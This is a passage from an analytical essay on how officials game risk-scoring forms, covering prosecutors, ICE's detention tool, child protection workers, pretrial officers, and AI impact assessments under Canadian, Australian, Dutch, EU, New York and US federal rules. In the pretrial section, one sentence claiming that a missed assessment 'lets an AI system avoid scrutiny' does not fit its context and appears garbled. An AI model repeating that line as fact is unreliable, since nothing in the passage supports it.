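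Drug cases offer a better test because a single input, the weight of the drug, can trigger a mandatory minimum sentence. These minimums come from separate laws, but they work like a cut-off on a checklist. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. The economist Cody Tuttle (2019) found in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* that the share of cases recorded at 280 grams then rose sharply, with a larger rise for Black and Hispanic defendants. Using data from several stages of the criminal process, Tuttle traced this bunching at 280 grams to the choices of about 20 to 30% of prosecutors. The bunching shrank in 2013, when the courts began to require stronger proof of the weight.

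The loan officers and Colombian officials used their inputs to get people approved, while these prosecutors used theirs to get people longer sentences. In each setting, excess cases appeared on the side of the cut-off that the person supplying the input preferred. The 2013 change suggests that a stricter standard of evidence can limit this kind of discretion without removing the cut-off.

The evidence supports only part of the critics' claim. Judges lost some discretion, and some prosecutors used theirs to push cases over a threshold. But prosecutors chose charges long before the guidelines existed, and neither study measures whether they gained as much influence as judges lost. The guidelines could still have made sentencing more consistent overall.

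### A tool that stopped recommending release

Officials can also change the results by rebuilding the instrument, without changing any answer or overriding any score. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people whom the government may deport. Since 2012 its officers have used a computer program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which weighs facts such as criminal history to estimate whether someone is dangerous or likely to abscond, then recommends what to do with them. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the government intended the program to curb detention.

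Officers and supervisors could disagree with the program. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied officers' written dissents from 2012 to 2016 to see whether officers had a punitive bias, meaning they were more likely to object to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. They found that context, such as the number and mix of cases at a processing centre, influenced officers' decisions to dissent.

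ICE responded to the supervisors' overrides by changing the program. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the program's scoring rules through a freedom of information request and a lawsuit. ICE had changed the points for certain offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics once rated as a low danger now counted as moderate. Evans and Koulish conclude that these changes served to reduce the rate of overrides. Supervisors agreed with the program more often only because its scoring had moved closer to their decisions.

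In 2017 ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations of its risk assessment tool. Reuters revealed the change in 2018. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, confirmed it and said it brought the process into line with an executive order by President Trump, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Accounts differ on whether the tool could still suggest bond, which lets a detainee go free in return for a financial guarantee. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* includes a statement that it could. But The Intercept (2020) reports that government data obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union show that this option disappeared in 2015.

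Officers could still release people after the change, but releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Hausman (2025) estimated this effect in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, using the suddenness of the change. Officers followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the program's advice.

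In about 50 of every 1,000 decisions, a person who would previously have gone free stayed in detention. A log of overrides would include none of these detentions, because the officers had followed the program's recommendations. The discretion lay with whoever decided what the program could recommend, and one change to the software affected every office at once.

### What an override rate can miss

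An override rate is therefore a poor measure of how much discretion officials have. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of risk instruments have suggested keeping overrides below 10% of assessments, or even to 2 or 3%. An agency could meet such a target by improving the instrument, by changing the weights until they gave the results officials wanted, as ICE did, or by leaving staff to change the inputs instead.

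The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the instrument. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models an official who can make only a limited number of overrides in a given period. The best strategy is to save them for the cases where they would do the most good, so the official lets some smaller errors stand. In records of caseworkers who assign people to services, overrides shifted towards whichever service had recently freed up places. A change in the number or direction of overrides may reflect a shortage of places rather than a change in caseworkers' view of the score.

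To trace discretion through a scoring system, a reviewer would need the overrides and the earlier versions of both the answers and the scoring rule. The federal probation data include overrides, and the European bank happened to keep earlier versions of its answers. Researchers had to sue to get earlier versions of the scoring rule for ICE's program. Canada's public code shows when officials change a weight, but with no overrides and no published drafts, the public cannot see when a department changes an answer before publication.

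## Interviews and observation of the people who fill in the forms

People who changed their answers on a form can sometimes explain what they did, even if nobody kept the earlier answers. Researchers who interview assessors or watch them work can also learn whether the decision came before the form, which the completed form doesn't show. Even records as complete as the European bank's log of attempts rarely show motive.

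### Decision first, form second

Child protection workers have given some of the most detailed accounts of how they fill in scoring forms. More than 30 US states use Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms for rating a child's safety and a family's risk of future abuse or neglect. Queensland, Australia, adopted the forms after a public inquiry, hoping to make workers' decisions more consistent.

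Gillingham and Humphreys studied how those workers used four of the SDM tools when taking in and investigating reports of harm. Their ethnography, *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), found that workers did not use the tools as the designers had intended. They also concluded that the tools tended to undermine the development of workers' expertise. In a separate article on the tool for rating a family's risk, Gillingham (2009) found that workers regarded it as "just another form to fill in" and did not use it to help them decide, so it failed to direct services to the children who most needed them.

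The clearest account of whether Queensland workers made decisions before completing the tools is second-hand. *why are changes made in child protection* (2014), a blog post about a later article by Gillingham, reports that workers went back and fitted the data to the tools to support decisions they had already made. The post doesn't give the number of workers who did this or how often, so it is evidence that the practice existed but not that it was the norm. The state's current policy, Queensland Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making* (2025), lists forms for safety and for the strengths and needs of parents and children, but none for family risk.

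Bosk (2015), in *All Unhappy Families*, interviewed 35 child protection workers in one American state and asked them to go through recent cases with her and then the forms for those cases. Once a worker found that maltreatment had probably occurred, the risk score largely determined what happened next. A low or moderate score put the family in Category III, and the agency referred it to community services. A high score put the family in Category II, which meant compulsory services and a listing for the offending adult on a state registry. Workers could override the form to raise a family's risk level but not to lower it.

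| How workers saw the form | Number | What they did when they disagreed with the score |
|---|---|---|
| A poor tool that they could work around | 11 | Adjusted answers to fit their own decision |
| A poor tool that bound them | 11 | Rechecked their answers, then accepted the result |
| A fair tool that rightly bound them | 13 | Deferred to the score |

Matt, one of the first group (the names are Bosk's pseudonyms), would write the category into his report before he looked at the form's result. When the two differed, he said, "I've got to go back and fix it". He would reread his answers and decide, for instance, that a problem he had marked was less serious than he had thought.

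The wording of the items made this easy. One item was whether the main caretaker currently has a substance abuse problem. William, another of the 11, would answer "no" for a parent doing well in treatment, but he knew colleagues who would answer "yes" because the parent was still in treatment. The state had already computerised the form, supplied definitions with examples and trained its workers extensively, so better instructions alone seem unlikely to stop the practice.

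Workers who would not alter the score used their discretion in other decisions. They still decided whether there was enough evidence to open a case, and some, believing that the parents meant well, closed cases they could have opened. Keisha visited a home with rubbish piled five feet high, where an honest assessment would probably have led to the children's removal. With her supervisor's permission, she kept the investigation open for six months instead of the usual 30 days, ordered a skip and helped the mother clear the house. This use of discretion was not gaming, because the home really did become safer.

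The workers who adjusted answers tended to be white men or to have long experience. Those who felt bound by the form were more often new staff or women from ethnic minorities, who may have expected closer scrutiny. *Standardizing Discretion in Child Protective Service Work*, which draws on 66 interviews in Michigan and Connecticut, describes a similar divide in offices where workers believed the tools drove decisions. Where workers felt freer, the divide disappeared, but they also said the tools' recommendations had little influence on them. Loosening the link between score and decision may therefore remove a reason to adjust answers, but it may also make the form much less useful.

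### Where pretrial officers have room

In many American courts, pretrial officers prepare the risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, most of whom helped run pretrial services, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings. Forty-eight of the interviews were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same instrument and manual.

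Virginia's officers must interview defendants in jail before scoring them, but some defendants are never interviewed and so get no score. An officer can decide that someone is too drunk or hostile to interview. In one jurisdiction, officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had refused, to avoid arranging interviews. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the client. Missing an assessment may keep a defendant in jail, but it lets an AI system avoid scrutiny.

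Officers then have to interpret what they hear. One told Riley that a defendant counted as employed if he worked at least 20 hours a week, whether or not he paid tax on the income. A colleague in the same agency put the minimum at 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. A man who does 25 hours of casual work would count as employed or unemployed depending on who interviewed him. The manual also lists drug treatment "in the past" as a sign of drug abuse and sets no limit on how far back officers should look.

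One officer used this leeway deliberately. If a defendant was on the cusp of a recommendation for release, the officer would "play with" the answers on employment and drugs to see whether the result changed. Usually it didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the better recommendation "if I think it is legitimate". The loan officers at the European bank tested answers in much the same way when an applicant was near the cut-off, but they had a bonus to gain.

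Officers in Virginia can also override the recommendation openly by giving the court a written reason. Under state guidelines, they should do so in no more than 15% of cases. Some officers get round the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in their reports without recording an override. Riley calls all these practices overrides, including changes to the answers, and compares them by four attributes: how far rules or conventions govern them, whether they leave a record that identifies the officer, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. A limit on formal overrides restricts the practice that leaves the best record but does not stop officers from altering answers.

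Kentucky has removed much of the freedom over inputs by having staff in state-run call centres calculate the scores with an instrument that needs no interview. But its pretrial officers also write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and history, and what they choose to emphasise can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### Why assessors bend an answer

Bosk's workers talked most about their distrust of the form. It adds points if a parent has more than three children or has been a victim of child abuse or domestic violence. Jade, who felt bound by the score, described a mother who scored as high risk because she had four children, one with serious mental health problems, and had survived rape and a violent husband. The mother worked with children, so a place on the registry threatened her job.

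Jade's objection is a stronger argument against penalizing a parent for having been a victim than against using that fact to predict harm. The parent couldn't control that history, but it may still make future harm more likely. Bosk points to the state's decision to use a forecast of future harm as a measure of how serious the present case was. This mother was put on a list of abusers because of a score that might reasonably have been used to give her extra help.

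Sympathy can push a score in either direction, depending on what a high score brings. Jackie, who thought about the registry when she scored a case, had reason to keep the risk level down. Bosk cites a 2000 study by Lyle and Graham in which workers in Illinois inflated risk scores to obtain services for their clients. In *Negotiated Risk* (2009), Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull drew on 71 interviews with criminal justice professionals and found that the professionals used their discretion to soften what they saw as the discriminatory effects of risk tools. They also liked the tools' apparent objectivity because it made decisions easier to defend in public.

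Fear of blame more often leads to caution. A pretrial officer told Riley that she would oppose bond for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, because she did not want a later crime to "come back on me". She preferred to let the judge overrule her. Another agency explained in a disclaimer on every report that the software had generated the recommendation and that it was not the staff's opinion.

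Judges can choose when to mention a defendant's risk score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of them. Judges there opened hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then said "despite" the score when they departed from it. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack, and in another case ordered detention despite a low score because the defendant had used a high-capacity gun magazine. Another admitted citing the score to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. The judges worried about newspaper stories on people they had released, but faced no comparable scrutiny for detaining someone harmless.

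Wanting to avoid blame can also encourage honest answers. The 13 workers in Bosk's study who trusted the form were partly relieved that it took responsibility off them. LaTonya could tell a family that the computer, not her own feelings, had set the category. That reassurance would be false if she had chosen the answers to get the category she wanted.

A heavy workload can make answers less reliable even when the assessor has no preferred score. Jennifer was supposed to assess a child's safety at the start of an investigation, but she filled in the form at the end, when she was ready to close the case. By then she knew her decision, and it would have taken some effort to answer as if she did not. Lack of time also affects the people who read the scores. One of Esthappan's judges found them most useful when he had just rushed into court and could not read the file. Time pressure can therefore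 make assessors less careful with their answers and decision-makers more reliant on the resulting scores.

These motives would combine differently on an AI form. A caseworker who lowers a family's score helps someone else and usually gains little herself, whereas a project team that lowers its system's score helps its own project, so sympathy and self-interest both favor a lower score. The effect of workload is probably more similar, since a team that has already built a system and promised a launch date will also fill in the form with the decision in mind.

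### How common is it?

Nobody can tell from these interviews how common these practices are. Bosk's participants volunteered at training sessions and a staff meeting or heard about the study from colleagues. Esthappan reached 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings in the four courts, which is a good share of a small group. People may also hide the rules they break, or exaggerate their independence to impress an interviewer. Matt and William used the same form in the same state, but Matt guessed that it matched his judgment 99.9% of the time, while William guessed that he disagreed with it in about 60% of cases.

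Records of ordinary work avoid some of these problems. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. One of Esthappan's judges described her own habits in the same way, which makes her account more believable. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared risk scores with caseworkers' notes and found significant discrepancies. Gamed answers would produce such discrepancies, but so would hurried answers or a form that didn't ask about the things workers thought worth writing down.

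The interviews also cannot show whether altered answers left children less safe or defendants worse off, because the researchers did not follow the cases. Other research does not answer this question either. A systematic review, *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker’s Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, found only three studies of how assessment tools affect decisions about neglect, too few to support a clear conclusion.

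### Can a false answer repair a bad form?

William thought changing answers was the ethical thing to do. He said the form determined decisions about people's lives, and he wanted it to reflect what he had observed. His argument is serious because the state gave him no way to lower a score, the people who wrote the form had never met the family, and an answer he believed was fair might keep a parent off the registry. Jade followed the rules, and a mother she did not consider dangerous faced losing her job. The call workers in Allegheny County also showed that people who know a case can sometimes spot an error in its score.

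But whether a harsh rating gets corrected depends on which worker a family gets. Lila, who also thought that the form had rated a family too harshly, went through it three times and refused to "fudge it". With William, the same family might have stayed off the registry. Preventing such differences between workers was one of the main reasons for introducing the form. William may also be wrong about some families, and a reviewer who sees only his final answers can't tell that he disagreed with the form, so has no reason to investigate.

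Workers who quietly change answers to correct a rating also make a bad form look better than it is. Suppose that honest answers would rate 100 families as high risk, and that workers correctly believe 20 of those ratings are too high. If they alter the answers, the agency's records contain 80 high-risk families and 20 moderate ones. When the agency later checks what happened to the families, the ratings look accurate because the records don't separate the workers' corrections from the form's own results. The agency then has no reason to fix the items that made the ratings too high, and the next worker who answers honestly will get the same bad rating. If the workers had overridden the 20 scores openly, the agency could have followed those families separately and learned whether the workers were right.

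*What Counts?* (Bosk, 2016) proposes that workers be able to ask to raise or lower a risk level, with committees of experts reviewing their requests. The form would also record how each risk factor relates to the present complaint, so that an old history of domestic violence would not count automatically. *The goldilocks problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) compares the policies of two states and traces differences in practice to the design of the tool and to state policy, rather than to individual workers. The tool combines a statistical prediction with professional judgement but gives little guidance on what to do when they conflict, and each state handles those conflicts differently.

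An open override would rebut William's strongest argument, since he could no longer say that a false answer was his only way to protect a family. Some temptation to answer falsely would remain, because requesting an override takes time and puts the worker's name on a decision that may go wrong. This could also discourage people from lowering scores even when they should. Overrides can be mistaken too, as the federal probation records show, but researchers could at least find those mistakes.

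On Canada's AI form, applying for an exception from a requirement takes far more effort than changing an answer. An official who thinks the form rates a harmless system as too risky may feel as justified as William did. Her case is weaker because she can object openly, and because if she is wrong, her department benefits while the people affected by the system bear the risk.

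## AI assessment forms in governments and companies

Governments have used AI assessment forms for only a few years, and few researchers seem to have watched officials fill them in. Most of the evidence comes from a pilot, several audits, public registers and a handful of completed assessments. The evidence includes no case of an official entering an answer she knew to be false, but it does include ratings that may be too low, systems that nobody rated, and rules that reward a low rating. Gaming could explain any of these, but an assessor who doesn't understand a risk will also rate it too low, and a busy department will leave systems out.

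### Australia's pilot

Australia's federal government tested a draft AI assessment form with volunteers from 21 agencies between September and November 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* describes a form with 11 sections. In the first three, an officer explained the proposed use of AI and rated its main risks. If every rating was low, a senior executive could approve the project at that point. Any medium or high rating required the officer to complete the remaining eight sections, which covered matters such as fairness, safety and legal review.

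The worst rating therefore decided the outcome, whereas Canada's form adds up the scores from each area. The Australian rule prevents low ratings in other areas from hiding a serious risk, but one borderline choice between "low" and "medium" can determine how much scrutiny a project gets.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* gives the results for the 43 uses of AI that agencies assessed.

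| Route through the form | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Closed after the first three sections as low risk | 22 |
| Went on to the extended assessment | 14 |
| Agency did not specify | 7 |
| **Total** | **43** |

Agencies reported only two high ratings. Some of the 14 extended assessments covered low-risk uses that staff continued to assess as an exercise, so fewer than 14 were rated medium or high. None of the 14 was completed during the pilot or got through legal review, and only a handful went before an internal governance body.

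The Digital Transformation Agency suggests several reasons for the low ratings and unfinished forms. Most uses were early explorations that involved no sensitive data, few agencies had AI in production, and staff had more urgent work than a voluntary exercise. But it also suggests that some officers knew too little about the risks of AI and gave low ratings to uses that should have gone on to the extended stage. Participants likewise said that officers "don't know what they don't know". Under-rating is suspected but not confirmed, because the organisers were studying how officers completed the form and did not check whether the ratings were right.

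A low rating also saved a lot of work. In nearly 90% of the 23 survey responses, completing the document took no more than five working days, while legal teams usually need at least several weeks to give advice. The formal models predict distortion where the required work jumps suddenly like this. But this is only an incentive, and probably a weaker one than usual, because an agency could abandon a voluntary assessment without lying about anything.

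The instructions made a low rating easier to justify by requiring officers to rate each risk after allowing for any measures to reduce it. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. An officer thinks wrong answers are a medium risk, but she plans to have staff check a sample of them, so she records the risk as low. If her other ratings are low too, the assessment ends before she reaches the sections on testing and monitoring, and nobody has asked whether the planned check would catch enough mistakes.

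These ratings also influenced policy. The organisers found no strong evidence that the government needed a central body to oversee high-risk uses, since agencies had reported only two such uses, but said the question might need another look if numbers rose. If officers do under-rate risks, though, relying on the number of high ratings will make outside oversight seem least necessary where it would help most.

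Respondents also reported benefits. Fifteen of the 22 who answered the question said that the form had helped them find risks that their existing processes would have missed. (The agency's chart gives 65% and its table 68%, apparently because the chart counts one blank response.) About 41% said that completing the form had led to changes in the project, and half said that a senior official had asked for more information before giving approval. The respondents were volunteers, five agencies sent no survey, and a change to a project does not always make it safer. Even so, respondents would be unlikely to give these answers if officials treated the form as a formality.

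The government published a revised tool on 1 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) confirms that officers now rate inherent risk. They place each type of risk on the matrix using written descriptions of likelihood and consequence, and explain the result. Another officer must approve the ratings.

This removes most of the credit for promises, but officers still have to make some judgements. The guidance defines inherent risk as the level that exists with "existing baseline or standard controls" in place. The officer with the chatbot can no longer count a new sample check unless she decides that such checks are already standard at her agency. Consulting outside experts is optional. The guidance also contains a request to be objective and honest and a warning that underestimating risks could lead to inadequate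 risk management, but these will mainly help officers who already want an accurate answer.

The revised tool also guards against narrow readings of its scope, because a use that meets any one of its tests must be assessed. One test is whether failure or misuse could cause "more than insignificant harm", which leaves much room for argument. Another is whether the agency designed the use to involve personal or sensitive data. An officer who believes that a project is harmless must still assess it if it meets this second test.

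### Dutch systems that nobody weighed up

An assessment form can reduce discretion only if someone completes it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems they were using or had used, and said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

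Organisations also often lacked the facts needed to fill in a form accurately. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because they had set no goals in advance. An official who has never measured a system's performance may be guessing when rating it, even in good faith.

The organisations classified most of their systems as minimal risk. Many of these ratings may be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly improve internal work, such as by turning speech into text, and do not directly affect citizens or businesses. The auditors still concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low risk, presumably because EU law imposes extra conditions on high-risk ones. They did not measure how far this incentive had lowered any rating.

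Independent experts could next re-rate some of the systems to see whether assessors favour low ratings or just make honest errors, but the sample must include both systems labelled low risk and systems labelled higher risk. Suppose that organisations have 100 low-risk systems and 100 higher-risk ones, and that honest assessors get 10% of each group wrong. They will label 100 systems as low risk, 10 of them mistakenly. Experts who re-rate only these 100 will find 10 under-rated systems and no over-rated ones, so the assessors will seem to favour low ratings. The experts will miss the 10 over-rated systems, which are among those labelled higher risk.

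### Completed assessments in Canada

Canada's published forms let outsiders examine individual answers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts overseas applications for visitor visas. The system groups applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An immigration officer still screens those applicants for admissibility, and only an officer can refuse a visa.

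Only nine of the form's 65 risk questions require a long written answer. Most of the others offer fixed options, so readers learn which option the department chose but little about how the system works. The assessment gives little detail about which facts about applicants the system uses, or how it classifies cases as complex. It refers to documented procedures for matters such as bias testing and audit trails, but repeatedly notes that many of these documents are not public. Outsiders can see that the department reports having the safeguards, but often can't check how good they are.

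The form placed the system at Level II, moderate impact. Yet the department chose "little to no impact" for the item about rights and freedoms. It explained that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive decisions and follows the relevant legislation.

That defence is reasonable on whether a computer can refuse someone a visa, but weaker on how the whole process affects applicants, because sorting can influence how long they wait. Das and colleagues also analysed Reddit posts by applicants, some of whom described waits of more than 200 days. One woman had reapplied for visas for her parents because she was pregnant and needed their help, and she worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances. Das and colleagues argue that the form fails to capture how waiting and uncertainty affect people's lives.

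The posts don't show that the sorting system caused these delays, and automatic approvals may have shortened the wait for some people. Posts about visitor visas made up only about 5% of the collection. The posts give reasons to dispute the answer, but they don't show that the official who chose it believed something else.

The department's answer that the algorithm was not difficult to interpret or explain is also contested, but it looks sounder. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation that reviewed the system, identified the model as a decision tree and praised its transparency. A decision tree reaches a result through a series of simple tests. The reviewers also recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. An expert with access to the model can therefore follow it, but applicants cannot because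 the department does not publish enough detail, and the officers who handle their cases do not see the rules either. The item does not distinguish between an algorithm that is easy to explain and one that someone has explained to the people it affects.

Canada also released a much broader list of government AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Staff were the users of most systems, and 86% of the systems were for internal use. The system's data practices were not specified in 24.4% of entries, and some entries gave only a phrase such as "internal documents".

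Many entries listed no limitations or possible errors, even for systems that classify or summarise information. Few described how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as reliable office equipment and leaves out the human judgement needed to use it.

These gaps make systems harder to scrutinise, but they are not evidence of gaming, because the register is an inventory and a short entry does not give a department a lower impact level. The 409 entries are also not a count of missing assessments, because many internal tools play no part in the administrative decisions that the directive covers. A reviewer could use the register to find systems that seem to need an assessment, then ask the department why it has not published one.

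Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, counted only five published assessments in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report from the directive's first years. They suggested that the COVID-19 pandemic, a lack of awareness among departments and the directive's exclusion of older systems might explain the low number. At that point, the directive did not cover decisions about the government's own employees, and the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under it.

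### Has anyone tested the scores for bunching?

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test of Canada's assessment scores. A researcher would have to deal with the small number of assessments and with changes to the form, which two assessments of employment insurance systems illustrate.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the first system, which helps manage the workload of benefit recalculations, show a score of 30 and Level I. The results for the second, which picks out recalculations likely to change a claimant's benefit, show a lower score of 27 but Level II.

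The lower score can produce the higher level only if the two forms had different scales or boundaries. With today's percentage boundaries, a score of 30 falls in Level I only if the maximum is roughly 120 points or more, and a score of 27 falls in Level II only if the maximum is below about 108. A researcher who charted the raw scores together would rank them in the wrong order. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warned in a review of Canada's assessments that people can misinterpret scores from such tools, especially when documentation is poor. For a valid test, researchers would first have to find out which version of the form each department used and convert each score into a percentage of that version's maximum.

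The mitigation score might be a better place to look for gaming. Every project that uses the current form faces the same 80% mark, whatever its risk score, so a researcher could pool projects from all four levels. If many projects scored just above 80%, the researcher could then check whether the 15% deduction changed their impact levels. Bunching only among projects whose level changed would suggest that departments were aiming for a lower level. If the other projects bunched there too, the cause might be more innocent, such as a habit of treating 80% as a pass mark.

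The researcher would also need the evidence behind the last few points to tell gaming from real safeguards. An official reviewer could probably get that evidence more easily than an outsider.

### Self-declared exemptions in the European Union

The easiest way to avoid a high score is to decide that the form does not apply. Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act allows this for some systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that would otherwise count as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this option. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must do at least one of four things:

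- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment in one of the sensitive areas

A recruitment tool that handles paperwork may qualify for the exemption, but one that limits who can get a job should not. A system that profiles people can never qualify.

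Draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, are meant to close some loopholes. A company might divide an AI recruiting tool into one part that sorts applications, another that extracts qualifications and a third that drafts a shortlist, then argue that each performs a narrow task. Under the guidelines, the parts would be assessed together as one system. A provider also couldn't rely on a general ban on high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or examples made those uses feasible and foreseeable.

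A provider that claims the exemption must still register its system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed ending this duty, but the Council and Parliament kept it in a simpler form after the EU's data protection bodies objected. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must also document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market or into service, and national authorities should be able to request that document.

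Registration makes this exemption much easier to contest than a private decision that a system is out of scope. A journalist or rival company can look up the entry and ask why a tool that ranks job applicants counts as preparatory. But the duty to register applies only to systems that the provider admits are in one of the sensitive areas, so a provider that decides its software is not a recruitment tool does not register it.

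A similar choice arises for AI in products such as machinery or medical devices, where classification can depend on whether the AI is a safety component. Under the amended law's preamble, this depends partly on the provider's intended purpose, and functions such as convenience and performance optimisation do not count. Under the draft guidelines, however, calling the AI a "performance optimiser" does not keep it from being a safety component if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard. If regulators follow the guidelines, the likely effects of a failure will matter more than the provider's label.

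The duties for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, providers have less reason to claim the exemption, and there will be little evidence of whether they claim it honestly.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 depends on employers to disclose their use of AI. It requires bias audits of automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and found that staff had misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls.

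The city had trouble finding violations when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post a bias audit, according to a Comptroller newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city received just two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a business website's account of the audit. The low number doesn't show that employers are complying, because job applicants who don't know that software screened their applications have no reason to complain about it.

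The same account describes a more direct check, in which city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17. A review that misses most of the problems provides little protection. The comparison doesn't show why the companies fell short. Some may have hidden their tools, while others may not have known about the law or may have believed it didn't cover their software.

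Public bodies in New York also have considerable discretion over their own AI. City & State (2026) describes a later state audit that criticised the city for making risk assessments consultative or voluntary and for relying on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That may reflect better reporting, but it doesn't show how many tools are still missing.

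The state government has similar gaps. New York Focus found that several high-profile AI programmes were missing from the state's self-reported inventory. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State Agencies* (Werner, 2025) reports that the state's motor vehicle department had exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review. The exemption shows discretion over scope more clearly than the incomplete inventory does, because somebody decided that the review did not apply. But neither case shows that an official gave a false reason to avoid scrutiny.

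### "High-impact" uses in US federal agencies

US federal agencies similarly classify some uses of AI as "high-impact". According to the National Law Review, a use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights, privacy or safety. Requirements for these uses include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal.

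The phrase "principal basis" leaves room for judgement. Suppose a system scores loan applications and an officer reads each score before deciding. If the officer nearly always follows the score, it is hard to deny that the score is a principal basis for the decision, but an agency could still describe the score as one of several factors the officer considers. As FairNow notes, the government's memo also lists categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, which should make some classifications harder to avoid.

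The classification can also affect how much the public learns. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), federal agencies can certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial software together on a form, but they must individually report any use they determine is high-impact. If an agency wrongly decides that one of these commercial uses is not high-impact, the public may never see a description that could help them spot the mistake.

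FedScoop found that roughly 40 agencies varied substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses. It reported that some agencies, including the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration, had identified none. These agencies do very different work, and some may have no such uses. A fair comparison would require giving staff at several agencies the same descriptions of AI systems and checking whether they classified them the same way.

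An agency can also apply for a waiver from a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories. One of the few in use was for a document-search tool at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory. A waiver openly departs from the rules, but an agency can avoid the same requirements earlier and with less explanation by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Swiss loan officers relied more on adjusted answers than on overrides when a colleague had to approve their ratings, but there is no comparable evidence about federal agencies. Agencies may be seeking few waivers because they can meet the requirements.

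### When software copies an answer

Companies often have to show that they comply with several sets of rules, and many use software to avoid answering similar questions repeatedly. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when such software copies one answer into many forms. They inspected the code of two EU-funded platforms, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, which help small and medium-sized companies with cybersecurity rules. Members of the team work on these platforms.

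On both platforms, some questions are linked. When a user saves an answer, the software copies it and the supporting document to every linked question, including those linked only through another question. An AI assistant can suggest new links, and if a user accepts them, the software copies later answers to more questions. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an assistant that drafts answers to several similar questions and lets the user accept them all at once.

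Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of compliance claims that rest on one answer as

1 + *k* × (*F* − 1),

where *F* is the number of sets of rules and *k* is the average number of links from a question to each additional set. With four sets of rules and three links, one answer supports 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 claims. They treat this as an upper limit, since the actual number depends on how many links a company's questions have.

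In one example, a company answers "yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known security flaws, and attaches the results of a software scan. The platform copies this answer into three other questions. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are based on incomplete evidence.

Although each question in the chain resembles the next, the links can produce a false answer to the last question even when the first answer is true. The last question is whether the company's products reach the market without known exploitable flaws. A company can assess its known flaws thoroughly and still sell a product that contains one.

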